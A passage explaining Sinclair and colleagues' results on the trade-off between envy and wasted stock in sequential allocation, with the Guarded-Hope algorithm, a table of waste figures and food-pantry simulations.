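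Sinclair and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If the planner allows envy of at most L, the amount of stock wasted is at least of the order of √T or 1/L, whichever is smaller. They also compare what people get with what they would have got if the planner had known all the numbers from the start. Whatever the planner does, the largest difference is at least of the order of 1/√T.

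A cautious planner can avoid envy entirely by giving everyone the same safe ration and wasting about √T units. The Guarded-Hope algorithm wastes less by allowing some envy. It calculates a safe ration and a slightly larger one, with a difference of L between them. At each stop, people get the larger ration if the remaining stock would still cover the safe ration for everyone expected later. Otherwise they get the safe one, so nobody's envy exceeds L. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the waste is as follows:

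| Rounds | Waste with no envy | Envy allowed | Waste with that much envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 100 |

Waste grows with the number of rounds, but the stock grows faster if goods per head stay fixed. With one unit of stock per round, the waste with no envy falls from about 3% of the stock to 0.1% as the number of rounds grows. In simulations based on a mobile food pantry, Guarded-Hope produced much less waste and envy than fixed cautious rations and other simple rules.

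This relaxation keeps most of the original test's appeal and stability, because people compare what they actually received and nobody would gain more than L by swapping. Sinclair and colleagues prefer it to a guarantee about chances, which treats one unit for certain the same as a one-in-ten chance of ten units. But it requires goods that a planner can divide finely, which rules out cars, kidneys and school places.
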